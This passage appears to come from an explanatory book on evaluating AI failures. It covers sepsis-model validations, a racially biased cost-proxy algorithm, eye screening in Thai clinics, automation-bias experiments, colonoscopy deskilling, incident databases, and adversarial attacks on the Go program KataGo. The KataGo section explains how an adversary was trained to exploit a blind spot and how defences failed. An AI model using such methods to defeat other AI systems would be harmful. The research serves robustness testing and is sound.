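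The objection is weaker for the Dutch model, which learned from data and discriminated. In that case it is mainly about how much of the harm to attribute to the model, since the law caused more of it. The objection is weaker still as a general principle. If software fails only when it departs from its instructions, then MCAS did not fail either, because it pushed the nose down exactly as its designers had specified. Leveson's point about flawed requirements applies to an averaging rule as well as to aircraft.

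Boeing's engineers did not intend to build an aircraft that dived because of one bad sensor, and better testing could have shown them that they had. Australian officials, however, already had a pilot study and legal advice in front of them. Testing can reveal a bad requirement, but it does little when the people responsible have already received the results and decided to go ahead. Someone outside the department with access to the legal advice and the power to act on it might have stopped Robodebt. The Ombudsman came closest to filling that role in 2017, but officials concealed the advice from him.

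## Independent tests of medical systems already in use

Hospitals record what a prediction model calculates for each patient and what happens to that patient afterwards. Researchers with access to both can test how well the model performs in a real setting, without waiting for a disaster or an official inquiry. They can seldom identify anyone the model harmed, because nobody knows what the staff would have done without it. They can also seldom explain a developer's choices, because they cannot force a company to hand over its emails.

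The best-known tests were of three systems that learned from data: a sepsis alarm and a program for allocating extra care, both in the United States, and an eye-screening program in Thailand.

### Reading a validation study

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software. Michigan's hospital had played no part in building the model. For every 1,000 hospital stays, the results were roughly these:

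| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the model raised an alert, here 22 of 66, or 33%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it raised no alert, 775 of 934, or 83%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were correct, 22 of 181, or 12%. This last figure matters most to a nurse who has to answer the alerts, and it depends heavily on how common sepsis is. If one patient in five on a ward had sepsis, about a third of the alerts would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

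All of these figures depend on the score a hospital sets as the threshold for an alert. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63 at Michigan.

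MedCity News's *Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find* (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time, which is a common misreading of this result. In the table, the model classified 797 of 1,000 stays correctly. A model that never raised an alert would have been useless, but it would have classified 934 correctly.

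### Epic's model at Michigan

Epic released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It adds up weighted information from a patient's record, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Wong's team examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

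The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis and raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays. Anand Habib, a doctor in San Francisco, said on a podcast that one patient's lung disease caused breathlessness and a fast heart rate, which set off the warning two or three times a day, and that nurses wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning a hospital should do first. It also said that their threshold was low and would suit a rapid-response team better than ward doctors and nurses, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But Michigan's hospital had adopted that threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases, and it would not have changed the AUC. Because the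 model's weights were fixed, a hospital could tune when the model sounded an alarm but not how it ranked patients.

Epic's best argument was that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and whom staff might therefore have missed without it. This would have benefited the patients if staff had acted on the alerts. There was one such patient for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

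### What the model had learned to predict

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains that the researchers and Epic had defined sepsis differently. He did not think Epic had miscalculated. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, an imprecise proxy for the illness because billing practices vary. It had also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained this way learns to recognise the cases that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise them, when an alert is least useful.

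The model even used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much its accuracy depended on what clinicians had already done. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital and calculated the results three times, discarding more of the later scores each time:

| Scores they counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
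|---|---|---|---|
| all scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| scores that also came before clinicians ordered any relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The middle row resembles the 2021 test. It still includes the model's scores for many patients whom somebody already suspected of having sepsis, because clinicians acted before the patient met the definition in 85% of the stays with sepsis. When the researchers removed those scores, the model did no better than chance.

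Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the data encoded clinicians' own suspicions, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). Another possible explanation is that prediction is harder early in a stay, when the record contains less information. To separate these explanations, the researchers built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. As a rough estimate, the harder task accounts for 0.09 of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost, and the model's reliance on clinicians accounts for the rest.

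A validation can also go out of date. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that sepsis alerts jumped at 24 American hospitals when Covid-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. A hospital that had tested the sepsis model in 2019 would have needed to test it again a few months later.

### Tests of the revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version replaced the weighted sum with a large set of decision trees and let each hospital retrain the model on its own records. It also adopted Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition of sepsis. An Epic spokesperson defended Sepsis-3 as the best definition for the new model in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, published by Becker's Hospital Review.

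The revised model is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site, so the original's worst fault seems to be largely gone.

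Most alerts are still wrong. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could get very different results.

The 60% sensitivity is also a favorable estimate. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable that early. These patients made up 30% of those with sepsis at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there to about 42%.

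Staff in these hospitals could see the alerts, which might have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis. That would make the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which is some evidence against this. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, without showing anyone the scores. Across 198,494 encounters, its AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition used to judge the quality of American hospitals, and 0.85 under one used for public health surveillance, so a developer could truthfully advertise any of the three figures.

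The mix of patients matters just as much. About two-thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and patients with minor problems such as a sprained ankle are fairly easy to score as low risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. Dutta and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi that found an AUC of 0.90 for the revised model in an emergency department, against 0.77 for the original. The mix of patients may also help to explain these results.

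The way researchers count scores can change how accurate a model appears. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the revised model at three hospitals near Boston without retraining it locally. They first used the common method, which takes the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never had sepsis, from the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

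The common method overstates the model's accuracy, partly because patients without sepsis usually leave sooner, which gives the model less time to raise a false alarm about them. It also ignores false alarms that came too early for patients who did develop sepsis. A weakness of the hourly method is that its results depend on the time window the researchers choose.

Hospitals often respond to false alarms by muting further alerts for several hours, and Wong and colleagues recommend this. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence a later alert shortly before sepsis set in. Muting therefore reduces the demands on staff attention but causes some missed warnings, so a hospital should test the alerts and the muting together.

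None of these three 2026 studies measured whether patients were better off. One earlier study reported 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after the original model's alerts began. Dutta and colleagues warn that this before-and-after comparison identified patients from billing codes. Staff looking for sepsis also find more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody receives better treatment. It is still unclear how many deaths either version has prevented or caused. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025, although Epic had offered a better version for almost three years.

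### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Bills were a noisy proxy for sepsis, but the errors in another proxy ran consistently in one direction. An American algorithm for selecting patients for extra care used cost as a proxy for illness. Health systems offered the patients with the highest scores extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients' care cost roughly $1,800 a year less than white patients' care for the same number of chronic conditions, partly because of unequal access to care. Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions, and next year's care will cost $9,000 for the white patient and $7,200 for the Black patient. An algorithm that forecasts both costs perfectly will rank the white patient higher. To reach the same score,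 the Black patient has to become ill enough to need another $1,800 of care.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found the bias by comparing the health of patients who had the same score. They had the algorithm's scores and medical records from a large hospital, so they could count each patient's chronic conditions and look for signs of uncontrolled illness. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs, the obvious way to validate such a model, would not have revealed the bias.

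The researchers then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation estimates how many places went to the wrong people, but not how much missing out harmed the patients who should have had them.

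The manufacturer repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients nationwide and confirmed the bias, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure, though some of that reduction was to be expected because the measure also counted chronic conditions. The number of conditions is also a proxy for patients' needs. It includes only diagnosed illnesses, so it could understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor.

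Kroll and colleagues point out that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias and still missed it in their choice of what the algorithm should predict. It is less clear why they chose cost, but it probably seemed a natural choice because insurers already hold cost data on everyone they cover and extra-care programmes are partly meant to save money. Leaving race out of the inputs did not help, since the bias was in the prediction target.

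### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's program for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, had an appropriate target. Its sensitivity and specificity were both above 90% in tests on stored photographs of the retina. In 2020, Emma Beede and other Google researchers described what happened when 11 clinics in Thailand began using it. Their study was based on observing and interviewing nurses and was not a validation of the program's accuracy.

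The nurses already photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose answer could take up to ten weeks. The program could produce a result within minutes, but it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images nurses submitted in the first six months. Google had designed it to reject poor images to reduce the risk of a wrong result. Clear photographs are harder to take in bright light because patients' pupils shrink, and only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Slow internet connections also delayed the uploads while patients queued.

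The study's rules required patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another site, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because of this. Rejecting a bad photograph can harm a patient, who may lose a day's work and have to travel a long way. The researchers later changed the procedure so that a specialist reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral.

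The program remained accurate in a study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, which Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in 2022. It detected 91% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who checked its work, and both had a specificity of about 95%. Even so, 2,412 patients, nearly a third, needed a referral, some only because their photographs were unreadable.

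## Experiments on human supervisors and on game-playing programs

Experimenters can give people the same cases and change one thing, such as whether the machine's advice is right. This lets them test what hospital records and crash reports cannot show, such as what a nurse would have done without an alert or whether a second operator would have looked up in time. However, the setting is artificial, because volunteers know they are being studied and their mistakes don't harm patients.

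### Complacency in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes supervisors miss failures. Forty volunteers flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The share that the routine caught stayed constant for some volunteers, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

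After about 20 minutes, the volunteers supervising a constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures than those supervising a changing one. Supervisors can apparently become less attentive when a machine performs consistently, even if it does not perform especially well. So the frequent interventions that the press reported for Uber's test cars would not necessarily have kept the operator in Tempe alert.

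When the volunteers only had to watch for malfunctions, they caught them very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This suggests that the other tasks had distracted them. However, each session lasted only 30 minutes, so the experiment did not test the longer watches that concerned Bainbridge.

A review of later research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a supervisor's attention. It found complacency in both experts and beginners, and found that simple practice does not eliminate it. These findings concern people who supervise a system continuously, so they provide little evidence about someone like Waymo's remote worker, whom a car consults briefly and without warning.

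### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Automation bias can lead a person to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or to act on a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how 27 radiologists respond to wrong suggestions. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing findings in breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

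| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was good. Experience mattered mainly when the advice was bad, and even the very experienced readers, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, got most of those cases wrong.

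Every reader saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so these figures combine the harm of wrong suggestions with the help of right ones. If, for example, inexperienced readers would have classified 70% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 50. If they reacted the same way to a better program, they would benefit from it as long as it was wrong less than about one time in six.

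*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. In some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With only 30 readings per group, the study cannot show that AI errors don't influence experts, and the mammography results suggest that they do.

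Neither experiment measures how often automation bias harms patients. A program that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably not stay in clinical use for long, and doctors who noticed its mistakes might stop trusting it, but rarer mistakes could be harder to notice. Experimenters also tend to include far more cases of disease than doctors normally see. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half the mammograms came from women with cancer, a proportion the researchers chose partly to study its effect on radiologists. In ordinary screening, nearly all the women are healthy.

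### Whether training, warnings and explanations help

Training does not seem to be enough. In 2025 a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

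Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of the doctors in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Since all the doctors had taken the course, the trial does not show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. The 2010 review concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

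General warnings have also failed. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being warned that the system was unreliable. This is not so surprising, because a general warning doesn't identify which cases to doubt, and checking every case from scratch would use up most of the time the system was supposed to save.

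A warning about the particular case seems to work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases, again with deliberate errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The score was the average rating from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

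The trial tested the two kinds of information together, so it does not show which one helped. The errors may also have been easy for the warning light to catch, because the researchers had inserted them and there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make it too, and the light could be green. The second check would then add much less, as with two people checking treatment plans on the same busy days.

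*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation helps only if the reader can check it, and a fluent one may make checking seem unnecessary.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors deferred more to AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, especially when the suggestion came with an explanation. Hospitals could therefore ask doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's, although this would use up some of the time the AI saves. It would not work for drivers or pilots, who have to respond to the machine as it acts.

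Dratsch suggested showing readers how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The later trial of warning lights somewhat supports the first idea, but the evidence on explanations is less encouraging for the second.

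### Colonoscopies without AI after doctors had used it

Bainbridge warned that people lose skills they no longer practise. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced a system that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. A random schedule set which days the system was on or off. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those done on "off" days in the three months after.

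The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The random schedule decided only which days had AI after the system arrived. The comparison of before and after was observational, so anything else that changed at about the same time could have affected the result. The workload did change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 of the study's examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 after. If doctors were hurrying, they might have found fewer adenomas for that reason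 alone, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking.

The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the original 28.4%, although after adjustment this difference could have been due to chance. If doctors had only become worse at working without AI, one would expect them to do at least as well with it as they did before. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would explain a fall in both groups. The fall on days without AI remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They also point out that the largest falls were at the clinics with the highest initial rates, which may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

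If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have got used to waiting for its marks and searched less carefully when there were none. The researchers suggest something similar. "Deskilling" may be the wrong word for this, because doctors with an average of 27 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, especially if they still work without AI on many days. Less careful searching would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

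The finding could also affect how researchers interpret trials of these systems. At the Polish clinics, AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% over the same three months. If using AI had already made the doctors worse at detection without it, part of that apparent benefit only offset the decline it had caused.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which doctors became neither better nor worse. An editorial on another study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. For clinics that always have AI available, how well doctors do with it matters more than how well they do without it. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that AI devices raised detection whatever the doctor's skill in a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US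 veterans' hospitals. No randomised trial has yet shown that these devices prevent cancers or deaths.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

Experiments on people are limited because no two supervisors are alike and each of them learns from one case to the next. Researchers can copy a program, freeze it and play against it thousands of times. The board game Go is especially suitable for such experiments because its rules are complete. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Go involves no fog, missing data or badly chosen proxy, and programs have played it far better than any human for years.

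*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program then searches through possible continuations before choosing a move, and it plays better when it searches more.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves, not from KataGo's. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary program would use its own network to predict its opponent's moves. The adversary had no access to the internals of KataGo's network, but it could get the network's output for any position. The researchers started with early, weak versions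 of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved, because an untrained adversary would never have beaten the full-strength version and would have had little to learn from.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

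The researchers trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games against the original KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

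The adversary beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, but it loses to human amateurs, so a single scale of playing strength cannot describe these results. KataGo's record showed that it was excellent in the positions that strong players normally reach, and it nearly always controlled the game well enough to stay in them.

The attack relied on a general plan that a person could understand. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent. The plan also worked against other Go programs, including some whose code is not public.

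KataGo had been public since 2019, and many amateurs and professionals had used it to practise and to analyse games. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness in those years of ordinary use, even though KataGo loses almost every time an opponent aims for it.

### Defences against the attack

In December 2022 KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. But after the researchers trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against that version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

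Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One consisted of nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The other used a different type of neural network. KataGo has a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer suspected that this was why it misjudged large rings. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

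| Defence | Newly trained adversary's win rate | Positions the defender searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences helped, and a known attack was easy to stop. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in most games. One new adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. However, each defended program still lost to a new version of the ring attack, although people find the variations about equally easy to handle and can quickly teach a novice to defend against them. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea. Researchers also found an unrelated attack,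 in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing.

Tseng and colleagues could train a new attacker against each repaired program, so they could tell whether a repair had fixed the general weakness or only the one known example. Accident investigators usually cannot test a repair this thoroughly. The operators of the Therac-25, for example, had to wait for the next patient to find out that another bug remained.

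The opponents in these experiments spent weeks of computing time looking for one player's weakness, so their win rates do not measure how often that player would fail in ordinary play. The results are more relevant where people gain from finding a weakness, as in fraud checks or automated trading. For other systems, such as sepsis alarms, which patients do not try to fool, the results show that very high average performance can hide a serious fault, but not how often anyone will run into it by accident.

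### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Ordinary tests can miss differences between models even without a hostile opponent. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models with about the same expected error on data like the training data. The equation *x* + *y* = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, because 3 and 7 solve it as well as 5 and 5. If the developer checks only the test score, nothing in the process favours the model that will work best on other kinds of data. Which model comes out depends on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that training starts from.

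The researchers, most of them at Google, trained 50 copies of a common image classifier on the same data and changed only those random numbers. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's result on the standard test did not predict its result on the pixelated pictures.

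They did the same with ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, the task of Google's program in Thailand. The copies behaved similarly on photographs from the types of camera in the training data. Their accuracy varied more on a new type of camera, and two copies that had matched closely on the familiar cameras differed clearly in how well their predicted risks fit the true rates of disease. There were only 287 images from the new camera, but the extra variation was larger than one would expect from the small sample alone. The evidence was weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. Its accuracy on some skin types varied more between copies than its overall accuracy did, but chance could explain this for most skin types.

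These experiments measured how much the copies differed, not whether any of them would have harmed a patient. The differences are a reason to test several copies under the conditions a clinic will face, such as with its own cameras, before choosing one. The researchers found that a model could do better on such tests without losing accuracy on the standard one.

The data or the target can build a fault into every copy of a model, which is different from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink helped predict cancer in the training pictures, so any copy trained to do well on them would tend to use it. The healthcare algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness also had this kind of fault, and retraining it with new random numbers would not have helped.

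KataGo's blind spot has something in common with both. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play, in which a program plays only against itself. If neither side ever builds a large ring, a wrong way of judging rings wins as many training games as the right one, so training doesn't correct it. Something in how Go programs learn probably also makes the mistake more likely, because the same attack has beaten KataGo, at least five other programs from different developers, and the one with a vision transformer. If chance alone decided which way a program learned, some strong Go programs should judge rings correctly.

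## Incident databases, recall counts and crash rates

The experiments with KataGo revealed a serious weakness but could not show how often it would matter in ordinary play. Working out how often a system fails in normal use requires a count of its failures and a measure of how much it is used. Several organisations keep public lists of AI incidents, but the amount of use is much harder to find out, and for most systems nobody outside the company knows it.

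### Who collects AI incidents

The best-known list is the AI Incident Database. Members of the public submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group reports about the same event under one incident number. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* shows that incident numbers had reached 1,697 by September 2026. Report numbers had reached almost 8,000, an average of nearly five reports per incident.

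Three other collections are widely used. AIAAIC is a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor that it describes as an evidence base for policymakers. Researchers at MIT run a tracker that sorts incidents by cause and type of risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions these collections use.

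| Collection | Where its incidents come from | What counts as an incident |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | public submissions, mostly news reports | alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system |
| AIAAIC | public submissions and public sources | a sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm |
| OECD monitor | news media it considers reputable | actual harm, direct or indirect, including violations of rights |
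| MIT tracker | the AI Incident Database | the same as its source |

The MIT tracker draws on the AI Incident Database, so the two are not independent evidence of a trend. Their definitions also don't specify what counts as a single incident. Robodebt issued unlawful debts to about 433,000 people, and a database could reasonably count that as one incident or as one incident per person.

A total also mixes very different kinds of event. Of the five entries at the top of the AI Incident Database's front page in September 2026, only one was clearly a case of a system doing its job badly. Software that takes notes for doctors had falsely recorded that an Australian patient used psychedelic mushrooms. In the other four, the harm came mainly from the person using the tool. Two police officers had tracked women through a licence-plate reader, a man had allegedly made fake sexual images of a former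 neighbour, and a student had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack.

### What gets into a database

One of the two licence-plate stories dated from October 2022 but entered the database almost four years later, within days of the other, probably because someone had gone looking for similar cases. A graph of entries by date added would show this as a rise in incidents.

Reporters influence the count even more. Suppose driverless cars have 20 crashes in a year and newspapers cover half, while a benefits system makes 1,000 wrong decisions and newspapers cover 1%. A database built from news reports will list ten incidents of each kind. Epic's sepsis model missed 1,709 cases at Michigan, and a journalist probably wouldn't have seen any of them as an AI incident.

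Companies could fill some of these gaps, but they disclose little. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed more than 30,000 filings by over 7,000 companies to the US securities regulator. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the statements were generic or gave little detail about how the company was reducing the risk. A warning to investors about AI risk also doesn't document an actual failure.

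Companies sometimes don't know about incidents involving their own AI systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They also found no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI, although other high-risk industries routinely record theirs. The US federal government tracks aviation incidents and medical device failures, but Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the government had no central database for AI incidents. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learnt of several recent incidents involving AI agents only because researchers, government testers or the companies concerned chose to disclose them.

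For these reasons, the number of entries is close to useless as a measure of how often AI fails. The databases are better for showing that a particular failure is possible, because one well-documented case is enough to show that. A hospital about to buy note-taking software can find the Australian patient's case and ask the supplier what would prevent a similar failure.

### Labelling causes from news reports

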